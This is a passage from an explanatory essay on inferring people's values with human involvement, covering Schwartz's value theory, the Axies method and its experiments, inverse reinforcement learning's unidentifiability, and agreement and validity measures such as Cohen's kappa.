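# Human-in-the-loop value inference and the validity of inferred values

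## What value inference is and where people take part in it

Value inference is the attempt to work out, from what people say and do, which values matter to them and how they rank those values. Policy makers need it when they want a decision to reflect what citizens care about, not just which option most of them chose. AI researchers need it because building a program that acts in line with people's values requires some estimate of those values. Software can sort thousands of choices and comments. People supply the evidence, label it, or correct the software's interpretation of it.

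Suppose a town asks its residents how to spend its energy budget, and one resident backs a subsidy for solar panels. An analyst who sees only this choice might infer that she values sustainability. But she may want a lower electricity bill, which would point to thrift. Both values could be behind her choice, or neither, if she backs the subsidy because the alternative was a wind turbine behind her house. If she writes next to her choice that panels pay for themselves in eight years, thrift becomes somewhat more likely, though people also give practical reasons for things they want on principle. A second person who checks the analyst's reading might bring it closer to the resident's values. He might also just share the analyst's hunch, in which case his agreement wouldn't make the reading more accurate.

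In what follows, a *value* is an abstract standard, such as fairness or security, that a person treats as a reason for choices. A *value list* is the set of named and defined values that an inference may use, and a *value system* is one person's ranking of the values on that list. The *subject* is the person whose values are being inferred, here the resident.

### Two general value lists

Many studies start from a ready-made list of values, most often one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. The original theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people one is often in contact with) and universalism (the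 welfare of all people, and nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values in the same action, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict. The circle is a continuum, so where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience, and the 2012 version divides it into 19 narrower values.

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) covers only what people find right and wrong. The theory has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. According to Haidt, these rest on five innate psychological systems, on which each culture builds its own virtues.

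In the solar subsidy example, sustainability fits under universalism, which includes the protection of nature, but thrift has no entry on either list, so an analyst would have to put it under security or power, or drop it. Because of problems like this, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call general lists too generic for practical use. They also object that experts drew up the lists without the active participation of the people concerned. They favour *context-specific values*, which apply to one decision context, such as landscape preservation in energy policy. The same group developed Axies, a method in which people, guided by software, compile such a list from citizens' written opinions. Supporters of general and context-specific values disagree less than they seem to. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with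 Instructions and an Introduction*, accepts that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can change a questionnaire's instructions to ask about one context.

### From behaviour to a ranking in three steps

Liscio and colleagues divide value inference into identification, estimation and aggregation. They infer values from behavioural data, their term for people's actions and the justifications people give for them.

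| Step | Question | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which values are relevant to this context? | Choices and justifications from many people | A value list |
| Estimation | How does each person rank those values? | The value list and one person's choices and justifications | That person's value system |
| Aggregation | What consensus do the individual rankings support? | All the individual value systems | One or more value systems for the group |

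A later dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024), adds a step between the first two called classification, which means detecting which values on the list a text expresses. Separating classification from ranking is useful because either can go wrong independently. A program may correctly label the resident's sentence about payback time as thrift, but an analyst may still be wrong to rank thrift above sustainability based on that one sentence.

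Errors in one stage carry over into later stages. If identification leaves thrift off the list of values, estimation attributes every bill-conscious choice to something else, and the aggregate includes that mistake.

Aggregation also requires a moral decision that data cannot settle. Suppose four residents rate the importance of sustainability at 8 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 0. What Liscio and colleagues call a utilitarian rule picks the consensus closest to the majority, which is 8. An egalitarian rule minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away, which gives 4. The egalitarian rule protects the fifth resident, but it is also easier to manipulate. If her true rating was 8, she moved the result from 8 to 4 by entering 0. Liscio and colleagues name this sensitivity to misreports as an open problem. They recommend computing several consensus systems when people cluster around different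 positions, since a single one might represent nobody.

### Who takes part, and with what knowledge

Four roles recur, and they differ in what the person knows.

The subject has the most direct, though far from perfect, access to her own reasons. An *annotator* labels texts or choices with values and must guess at whatever they leave unstated. An *expert* has training in value theory or in the field concerned, such as energy policy. Training in value theory helps a person distinguish benevolence from universalism but gives no special insight into what a particular resident thinks. A *moderator*, who may be a person or a program, guides a discussion or mediates between people who disagree. Moderators influence the evidence because what people say depends on what they are asked. One person can hold two roles, as when an expert annotates.

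Any of these people can take part at any step. Experts often draw up the value list, sometimes after annotators have read the raw opinions. Annotators label the examples used to train a text classifier. Subjects can confirm or reject the estimated ranking. Moderators, for instance on an online discussion platform, can prompt subjects to say more before estimation begins.

Liscio and colleagues argue that a chain of purely computational methods is unlikely to estimate value systems well, because people's priorities are often implicit even to themselves and leave few traces in the data. Questionnaires have a different weakness, as they tend to produce incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose guided self-reflection and deliberation with others, so that people become aware of their priorities in a concrete situation. Their example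 is Amber, an invented citizen in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from that of the group. An AI agent working for Amber looks for the cause. If the value list does not cover what she cares about, the values need to be identified again. If the software misinterpreted her behaviour, her value system needs a new estimate. If Amber disputes that she differs from the others, the aggregation is in doubt. The agent might ask her why she upvoted a particular proposal, or show her the values it inferred from her arguments.

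The Amber example comes from a paper that sets out a research agenda, so it is a proposal, not evidence that the procedure works. If Amber changes her ranking after seeing the agent's, the change is also hard to interpret, because she may have discovered what she valued all along or she may have adopted the agent's suggestion. The second effect is called *anchoring*, where a person's judgement drifts towards a suggestion they have already seen.

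Human attention is limited, so many systems use *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the items that people judge next. Liscio describes the most common rule, uncertainty sampling. A program predicts labels for every unlabelled item, sends annotators the batch whose predictions have the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible labels), retrains on their answers, and repeats. A comment with a predicted 50 per cent chance of expressing sustainability has an entropy of 1 bit, so it is sent before one with a predicted 95 per cent chance, which has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. Other rules favour items that are typical of the whole collection, or unlike anything already labelled. Active learning saves labour, but with uncertainty sampling, annotators may never see items about which the program is confident but wrong.

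### Why choices alone do not settle values

An engineer might instead try to infer values from what people do, without using annotators. The most developed method of this kind is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function (the rule that assigns the rewards) from its policy (the rule that links each situation to an action) or from its observed behaviour.

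Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000, when they introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes three causes. First, a reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the observer saw. Second, doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Third, two different rewards may recommend the same actions in a given environment, an ambiguity that observers can resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The problem is still ill-posed in current work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the competing algorithms as different principles for selecting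 one reward function from a set that fits equally well.

All of that assumes an agent who chooses well, but people often don't. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this makes the ambiguity much worse. The paper describes a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). The resident is again an example, this time with three options on the ballot and two accounts of her.

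| Option | Reward if she is rational | Reward if she is anti-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Solar subsidy | +2 | −2 |
| Wind turbine | 0 | 0 |
| Gas plant | −3 | +3 |

A rational resident takes the option with the highest reward, and an anti-rational resident with the opposite rewards takes the one with the lowest. Both choose the solar subsidy. If the subsidy is removed from the ballot, both choose the turbine, the first because 0 is higher than −3 and the second because 0 is lower than +3. More ballots will not distinguish the two accounts, because both imply the same choice on every possible ballot. The same holds for any planner p and reward R. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the observed behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, such as one that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward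 is.

Most of the paper explains why choosing the simplest explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so the reversed account is about as simple as the true one. Some absurd accounts are simpler still, such as one in which the resident gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. A believable account would have to state how strong each of her biases is, and that takes a lot of information. The claim that believable accounts must be complex is weaker than the others because it is a conjecture with qualitative support. The simplicity results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, a term that rests partly on intuition.

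Opposite rewards can fit the same choice even if we make the small assumption that no resident is anti-rational and votes for what she hates. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice plays poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and believe from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big, take his confident play as a sign that he has the better hand, and call in order to lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in that hand, and under either one Alice acts sensibly given what she believes. In practice an observer would watch her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but reply that inferring a person's motives from those situations already requires a great many assumptions.

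Some of those assumptions are built into software. A common one is noisy rationality, which assumes that people usually choose the better option and make random mistakes, with worse options less likely. Real mistakes tend to repeat. Under this assumption, a resident who forgets every month to switch on the washing machine at the cheap night rate will look like someone who does not care about money. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. It also includes the caveat that no simple model is likely to capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour.

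Even a correct reward function would not identify the value behind a preference. It might show that the resident likes the subsidy more than the turbine, but not whether she likes it for the climate or for her bank balance. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, observe that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and that the same value can lead people to opposite positions. For example, one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, while another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community.

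### What a human judge adds

People read each other's motives all the time and often agree about them. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. An annotator who reads the resident's choice as thrift has assumed that the resident knows what panels cost and meant to pick that option, and that saving money is something people want. The annotator supplied these assumptions, which are sensible and which software needs to get started.

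People's judgments about behaviour also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people within one culture disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's reports about their own values shift even with the order of the questions. Asking the subject herself therefore doesn't remove the problem, although she knows things about her reasons that nobody else does. When several judges from the same university department agree about the resident, their shared department may be part of the reason.

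### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish *reliability* from *validity*. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements agree, and validity is the degree to which an inferred value matches the value the subject holds. If two annotators both label any mention of solar panels as sustainability, they will agree perfectly but mislabel every resident who wants the panels only for a smaller bill.

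Studies of value labelling often report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. In this invented example, two annotators, A and B, decide whether each of 100 comments expresses sustainability.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A says no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 comments, an observed agreement of 0.85. If each had given the same number of yeses at random, they would both have said yes 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the time and both said no 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the time, for an expected chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

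The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare values. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, both annotators say yes to 2, each alone says yes to 4 more, and both say no to the remaining 90. They agree on 92 per cent of the comments, yet kappa is only about 0.29, because two people who say no to nearly every comment would agree on most of them by chance.

Researchers score a program by comparing its output with *reference labels*, which they treat as correct. *Precision* is the share of a method's findings that are correct by those labels, and *recall* is the share of the correct findings that the method makes. If B's answers in the table are the reference, A has a precision of 20/25, or 0.80, and a recall of 20/30, or 0.67. If A's answers are the reference instead, B has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. These scores measure agreement with the reference, whether or not it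 is right about the residents, so a high score against annotators' labels is evidence about the residents only to the extent that the labels are.

Establishing validity requires several other kinds of evidence. An instrument has *content validity* if it covers every part of the concept it is meant to measure. Schwartz's original definition of power includes status and prestige, but Schwartz and colleagues found that his 40-item questionnaire had no item about keeping face, so part of the concept went unmeasured. A list of values for energy policy that omits thrift is incomplete in the same way.

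*Convergent validity* means that different methods meant to measure the same value give similar results, as when a resident's questionnaire answers and her written comments both rank thrift highest. This agreement is weak evidence unless the methods are independent. A program trained on an annotator's labels, for example, will tend to agree with that annotator.

*Discriminant validity* concerns the reverse, whether measures of different values can be told apart. When Schwartz mapped people's answers to four of his questionnaires, the share of samples in which all ten values were distinct ranged from 30 per cent for the oldest questionnaire to 80 per cent for the newest. His figures also show that reliability and validity can be only loosely connected. The 21-item version has the lowest average reliability of the four (0.57 on a scale where 1 means that all the items for a value rise and fall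 together), yet it separated the ten values in 79 per cent of samples, compared with 44 per cent for the 40-item version, which has a reliability of 0.64. The comparison is imperfect because the 21-item samples were much larger and came from richer countries, both of which make the values easier to separate.

*Predictive validity* is how well a measured value forecasts something else, such as an attitude or a later choice. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that split security into the safety of society and the safety of oneself. Concern for society's safety strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not predict it. A single score for security would have hidden this difference.

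An analyst can predict a resident's votes correctly without knowing what she values. The rational and the anti-rational resident cast the same vote on every ballot, so an analyst who mistakes one for the other will predict her votes just as well as an analyst who identifies her correctly.

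## Finding which values matter in a given context

An analyst can infer only the values on the value list, so whoever writes the list limits the findings before anyone reads the residents' comments. The list can omit a value that matters, or it can be too coarse. Suppose one resident wants wind turbines to protect the climate, and her neighbour opposes them because they would spoil the view over the lake. An analyst using Schwartz's ten values could reasonably put both under universalism, since both residents want to protect nature, and would then report that they share a priority. If the list had separate entries for sustainability and landscape preservation, the analyst could see what they disagree about.

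Definitions of values matter too. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, give the example of privacy, which can mean being left alone or controlling what others do with one's data. An analyst with the first meaning in mind would misread many complaints about social media. They also point out that someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic, so even a correct general ranking can mislead a government deciding on a lockdown.

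### Ready-made lists and lists built from people's own words

A list of values that experts wrote in advance has advantages. Schwartz has spent decades revising his, and researchers who use it can compare results across countries and years. His theory also predicts which values conflict, whereas an analyst with a new list has to work out those conflicts.

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche criticised the general list of values that comes with value-sensitive design, a set of methods for building technology that respects human values. They argued that such a list steers designers towards values they already expect to find, and that designers should first study how the people concerned express their values. This is difficult because most people don't naturally reflect on their values. Alina Pommeranz and colleagues concluded in 2012 that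 people need something concrete to prompt that reflection.

Some evidence supports drawing values from people's own words. Liscio and colleagues cite work by Ryan Boyd and colleagues, who found that values drawn from free text, such as Facebook status messages, predicted everyday behaviour better than values from questionnaires. But Boyd's group looked for general values, and there is less evidence for the separate choice of building a list of values for one context. Liscio and colleagues cite an exploratory study of aggressive driving to support the claim that values specific to driving can explain behaviour on the road better than general ones.

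### How Axies turns opinions into a list

In Axies, software shows an annotator one written opinion about energy policy at a time, and the annotator decides which value, if any, lies behind it. This is easier than deciding directly which values matter in energy policy.

The opinions in the published experiments come from participatory value evaluations. In these surveys, a government presents citizens with a fixed set of policy options and their expected effects, and asks which combination they would recommend within the government's limits. Participants can add their reasons. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again during the COVID-19 lockdown wrote that "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". An annotator might infer that this person values mental health, although they never use the term.

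The COVID-19 survey produced 59,461 such opinions, far too many for a small group to read, so software chooses which ones the group sees. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts a word or sentence into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares two vectors by their *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

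Values need vectors as well. An annotator gives each value a name and some keywords, and the software adds up their vectors. If M(x) is the vector of a text x, n is the value's name and the k's are its keywords, the vector of the value v is

M(v) = (M(n) + Σ M(k)) / ‖M(n) + Σ M(k)‖

Dividing by the length of the sum gives every value a vector of length 1, however many keywords it has.

The software chooses the next opinion by *farthest-first traversal*. The pseudocode in an earlier conference paper, *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), scores each unread opinion by its distance to the nearest opinion already shown or value the annotator has written down. The software then shows the opinion with the highest score. The scoring includes opinions shown to anyone in the group, so that the annotators don't all read the same ones, but it includes only the annotator's own values.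 The software picks the first opinion at random because there is nothing yet to measure from.

This example of one selection step uses invented points in two dimensions. An annotator has just read "Panels would halve my bill", which lies at (1, 0), and three opinions remain. She adds the value thrift, whose name also lies at (1, 0) and whose only keyword, "bill", lies at (0.28, 0.96). Dividing their sum, (1.28, 0.96), by its length, 1.6, gives the vector for thrift, (0.8, 0.6).

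| Unread opinion | Point | Distance to the opinion just read | Distance to thrift | Score (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My parents need a cheaper tariff" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "Insulate the rented flats first" | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Turbines would spoil the lake" | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.72 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For the first opinion and thrift, the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which gives a distance of 0.04. The software shows the opinion about the lake, which has the highest score. If the annotator had not added thrift, the software would have shown the one about rented flats, which is farther from the opinion she just read. Her new value changed the order because insulation is close to something she has already written down.

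This rule should help annotators find rare values, since a comment unlike the others comes up early. However, the distance reflects the meaning of the whole sentence, not only the value behind it. Sentence-BERT may well place "Turbines will save the climate" close to "Turbines will spoil the lake" because both are about what turbines will do. An annotator who has read the first might then wait a long time for the second.

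After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value, change the name or keywords of an existing one, or move on. When she names a value, the software suggests the five words most similar to that name as keywords. These suggestions could anchor her, but because they appear after she has chosen the name, they mostly affect how broadly she understands the value.

The annotator also decides when to stop. Liscio and colleagues advise her to continue until several new opinions in a row have left her list unchanged. To help her judge this, a chart shows one bar for each opinion. The bar's length is the distance at which the software found the opinion, and its colour marks what she did with it. If one of her values still seems vague, she can ask for unread opinions that resemble it.

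The annotators then meet to merge their lists. Three lists of 11 values, about the average in the COVID-19 experiment, contain 33 values and 528 possible pairs. The software shows the most similar pair first, because the group will probably merge it, and every merge shortens the list. The annotators who wrote the two values explain them and can look up the opinions that prompted them. The group then merges the pair, rewords one or both values, or leaves them unchanged. If it leaves them unchanged, the software doesn't show that pair again. The group also decides when to stop.

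Finally, the group checks each remaining value against five of the six features that Schwartz uses to describe values. Axies drops the requirement that values hold across contexts. The group also writes a defining goal for each value, which states what a person who holds it wants. For economic prosperity, one group wrote "Being able to pay and afford what you need".

### Four lists from two groups

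Liscio and colleagues tested Axies on two Dutch consultations from spring 2020, the COVID-19 survey and one that collected 3,221 opinions from residents of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân about its energy policy. The six annotators were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers who worked on topics related to values. They were split into two groups, each with two computer scientists and one member with a background in technology and policy, and each group made a list for both consultations.

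Each annotator spent a little over an hour reading opinions for each consultation, and the groups took 105 to 120 minutes to merge each set of lists.

| Consultation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
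| Energy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

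Landscape preservation and energy independence are the kind of entry a general list lacks, and a municipality could use residents' views on them directly. Other entries are less convincing as values. It's hard to see how anyone could hold inevitability as a standard, and feasibility sounds more like a judgement about a policy than a reason for wanting it.

Neither energy list has an entry named thrift or affordability. The keywords of another value may cover these ideas, or the participants may not have written much about their bills. Still, an analyst with only the value names would have trouble classifying a resident who wants solar panels because they pay for themselves in eight years. A list built from people's own words may still leave out some of their reasons.

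The annotators also saw only a small part of the COVID-19 opinions. Even at ten opinions a minute, which is fast for working out a stranger's motives, three people reading for 69 minutes each would read about 2,100 of the 59,461, or 3.5 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on how well the farthest-first rule spreads their reading across the range of opinions.

### How the lists compared with Schwartz's

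In the second experiment, two raters judged all 57 values, 47 from the four lists and ten from Schwartz. They saw the values in random order and did not know which list each came from. For each consultation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policy maker. The raters, whom Liscio and colleagues call policy experts, were graduate students with a background in technology and policy who knew the consultations from earlier projects.

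The values made for a consultation scored significantly higher for it than Schwartz's values or those made for the other consultation, and the differences were large. Schwartz's values did better for COVID-19 than for energy, probably because the pandemic affected so many parts of life. Landscape preservation would be expected to be more useful for energy policy than hedonism, so the experiment mainly confirms that the annotators stuck to the topic. The experiment also measures usefulness to a policy maker, which is different from validity. A municipality might find it very helpful to know how much residents care about energy independence even if few of them had ever thought about it.

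The two raters' agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.74 after they talked, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical ratings and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. According to Liscio's dissertation, they discussed only the two values on which their ratings had differed by more than two points, and they could change those ratings. Agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on the Axies values and stayed at 0.51 on Schwartz's values. Because the increase came from the raters settling those two differences, it isn't independent evidence that the ratings are right.

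The same two raters had already judged the 47 Axies values for the conference paper, so the stability of their opinions can be checked. The main result held both times. In the first study, the COVID-19 values scored higher for COVID-19 than for energy with an effect size of 0.88, which means that a randomly drawn rating for COVID-19 was higher than one for energy far more often than it was lower. Judgements about single values were less stable. Liscio and colleagues reported in 2021 that care and representation had scored below 3 for their own consultation. In the 2022 study, representation scored low again, but care did not, and the other low scorers were control, technological innovation and equal opportunities. The raters also agreed less than in the first study, where their agreement was 0.77 at first and 0.91 after discussion. Two raters can apparently confirm that a whole list suits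 its context, but their judgement of a single value may change when they rate it again.

For the third experiment, Liscio and colleagues recruited crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Of the 115 who finished, 72 passed the attention checks. Each read a short introduction to values and the consultation, then worked with one value list.

The workers found most of the Axies values clear. On a five-point scale, 38 of the 47 scored at least 4 on average, and only distrust, from an energy list, fell below 3. But Schwartz's values were significantly clearer than the energy values, by a large margin, and at least as clear as the COVID-19 values. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the years spent refining Schwartz's list, and to specialised Axies values such as energy independence, which mean little to a layperson.

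Schwartz's list also had slightly fewer pairs that were hard to tell apart, with 11.1 per cent scoring below 3 for distinguishability, compared with 14.3 per cent for the Axies list on COVID-19 and 22.5 per cent for the one on energy. The overall difference between the Axies lists and Schwartz's was not significant. Schwartz's difficult pairs are predictable from their positions on his circle of values. Conformity and tradition are neighbours and scored 1.67, while conformity and self-direction are on opposite sides and scored 5. The Axies lists have no such arrangement, so nobody can say in advance which of their values overlap.

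The workers then labelled 100 opinions from each consultation, with three workers per opinion for each list. They used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more on where those values applied, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. Average agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, and only two of the ten reached the level usually called fair. Many Axies values reached that level and some went well above it, though agreement was low for every list.

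Higher agreement is useful to anyone who needs consistent labels, but it doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate. Workers may recognise the writer's reasons more easily when the list of values fits the subject. Or they may match words, choosing landscape preservation whenever a comment mentions the landscape, much as the two annotators took every mention of solar panels for sustainability. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody asked the people who wrote the comments what their reasons were.

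### Whether another group would find the same values

If two groups read the same opinions and produced unrelated lists of values, the lists would reflect the groups more than the citizens. Liscio and colleagues used the crowd workers' labels to test whether the lists were related. They counted an opinion as expressing a value if at least two of the three workers labelled it with that value. They then compared values from the two groups by dividing the number of opinions labelled with both values by the number labelled with either. This ratio, the *Jaccard similarity*, is 0 when two values share no opinions and 1 when they share all of them.

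Every value in one group's list had a similarity above 0 with at least one value in the other group's list for the same consultation, and Liscio and colleagues conclude that no value belongs to one group alone. Some matches were obvious, such as economic prosperity and economic security. Others paired values with different names, such as planning for rainy days and technical reliability, which both concern preparing for the unexpected. Sometimes one group split a value that the other kept whole. For example, fairness in the second energy list corresponds to equal opportunities and regional benefits in the first.

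A similarity above 0 is easy to reach, though. Two values with ten opinions each need to share only one, which gives a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. Schwartz's list reached it almost as often, although it was not made for either consultation. Each of his ten values overlapped with at least one value in each of the four Axies lists, except for conformity, which had no match in one energy list, so the list succeeded in 39 of 40 cases. These overlaps were mostly small, so the strength of the matches between the two groups would be better evidence. Liscio and colleagues did not test that strength statistically, and they say that their finding on consistency needs confirmation.

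A shared name also doesn't guarantee that two values overlap. Conformity appears on both Schwartz's list and the second group's COVID-19 list, so an analyst who compared the lists by name would have counted a match. Yet Schwartz's conformity had negligible overlap with every value on the COVID-19 list, including conformity. The workers may have used one of the two too rarely for any overlap to appear, or the two definitions may have led them to different comments.

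The groups were also similar, which makes their agreement less informative. All six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. They all did research related to values, so they probably knew the standard lists of values, and the final step of Axies had them check their work against Schwartz's description. Liscio and colleagues say that annotators need not be design experts, but the experiments included no annotators from other backgrounds, such as retired farmers or nurses. Some annotators couldn't read Dutch, so all six worked from machine translations, which may also have led to shared mistakes.

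Citizens took part only through what they wrote. They didn't choose the values, and nobody showed them the finished lists to ask what was missing. Asking them would test content validity directly and wouldn't be especially expensive. The people who answered a survey may also differ from those a decision affects. Liscio and colleagues note that a list built from residents' opinions might not suit healthcare providers, who had their own stake in the pandemic.

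The experiments also don't show how much the software contributed. Liscio and colleagues did not test a version without the AI components, in which annotators would read randomly chosen opinions and merge their lists by hand, though they suggest this comparison for future work. Without it, the case for farthest-first selection is theoretical.

Axies also requires somebody to have already defined the context, which may be easy for a municipal consultation but is much harder for an AI system that answers questions on any subject. *Re3Culture*, the framework in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), starts from this problem. It classifies the topics in which cultural values arise and the kinds of help people ask a language model for, such as personal advice or an opinion on a social issue. This classification identifies situations in which values matter, but someone still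 has to find the values in each of them.

### Extracting values without annotators

Annotators read slowly, so a language model that could extract values by itself would save a lot of work. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this for single paragraphs. The models extract three kinds of statement. Observations are claims about the world, true or false, for example that colostrum, the first milk after birth, strengthens a newborn's immune system. Evaluations are judgements, for example that urban hospitals are corrupt. Agendas are claims about what people should or should not do, for example that mothers should feed colostrum to their babies. The models also record whether the view belongs to the writer or to someone else mentioned in the text.

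The output is a collection of sentences, which is more specific than a list of values. "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns" could rest on health, tradition or obedience to a doctor. To turn such rules into a short list of values, someone would still have to do what the Axies groups did when they merged their lists.

Keeping observations separate from agendas helps distinguish disagreements about facts from conflicts of values. Friedman and colleagues applied the method to 50 documents from interviews in India, in which mothers explained why a woman might give her newborn colostrum or cow's milk. Both sets of explanations presented mother's milk as healthy, but those for cow's milk described colostrum as dirty or as a cause of fever and vomiting. Both sides may care most about the baby's health but disagree about the facts. An annotator with only a list of values might mistake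 this for a conflict of values.

People are still involved in this method, but earlier. Three annotators wrote down the statements they found in 512 paragraphs from news articles, academic journals, social media and interviews, and met weekly to discuss difficult cases. Friedman and colleagues used 480 paragraphs to train two small language models, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, and kept 32 for the test. The models therefore learned what these three people, after discussion, counted as an observation, an evaluation or an agenda.

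For the test, two new judges rated the statements that two human annotators and three models had extracted. The third model was GPT-4, which had no special training but saw 12 worked examples. Without knowing who or what had produced each set of statements, the judges scored it from 1 to 5 for completeness and concision, and also rated the individual statements. GPT-4 did significantly worse on concision, and one of the humans produced significantly better sets and better statements overall than the other human and the three models. No other difference was significant. The judges did no better than chance at guessing whether a person or a machine had written a set.

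Friedman and colleagues conclude that their trained models extract values at a human level. That is fair if the comparison is with the weaker of the two human annotators, but with only 32 paragraphs, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The models are also old, so GPT-4's wordiness is weak evidence of what a current model would do. A more lasting limitation is that the judges compared the statements with the text and the annotators' guidelines, and had no information about what the writers meant. Friedman and colleagues warn against attributing the extracted values to the writers and call them "plausible value implications".

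*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger dataset with less human involvement. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic, and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. A Claude model then identified 3,307 different values in the assistant's replies and 2,483 in what the users wrote. To organise the assistant's values, the researchers turned their names into vectors, as in Axies, and used an algorithm to group similar ones into a hierarchy with five top-level categories. People edited the names and descriptions of these groups, whereas in Axies annotators argue over each pair of values before merging it.

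Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This figure is closer to precision than to recall, because a reviewer who approves the values a model listed may not notice the ones it left out. Seeing the model's finished answer can also anchor reviewers' judgments.

The hierarchy covers the assistant's values, but the same study shows how hard it is to collect people's values. For privacy reasons, Huang and colleagues had the model record only values that users stated outright. If someone planning a family reunion said they wanted to strengthen family bonds, the model recorded family bonds, but it did not infer a concern for poorer relatives from a question about a cheap campground. Under this rule, the model recorded no human values in 54.9 per cent of the conversations. The most common values in the rest were authenticity,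 efficiency and clarity, which may describe what users wanted from a piece of writing more than what matters to them in life.

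## How experts, crowd workers and models label texts with values

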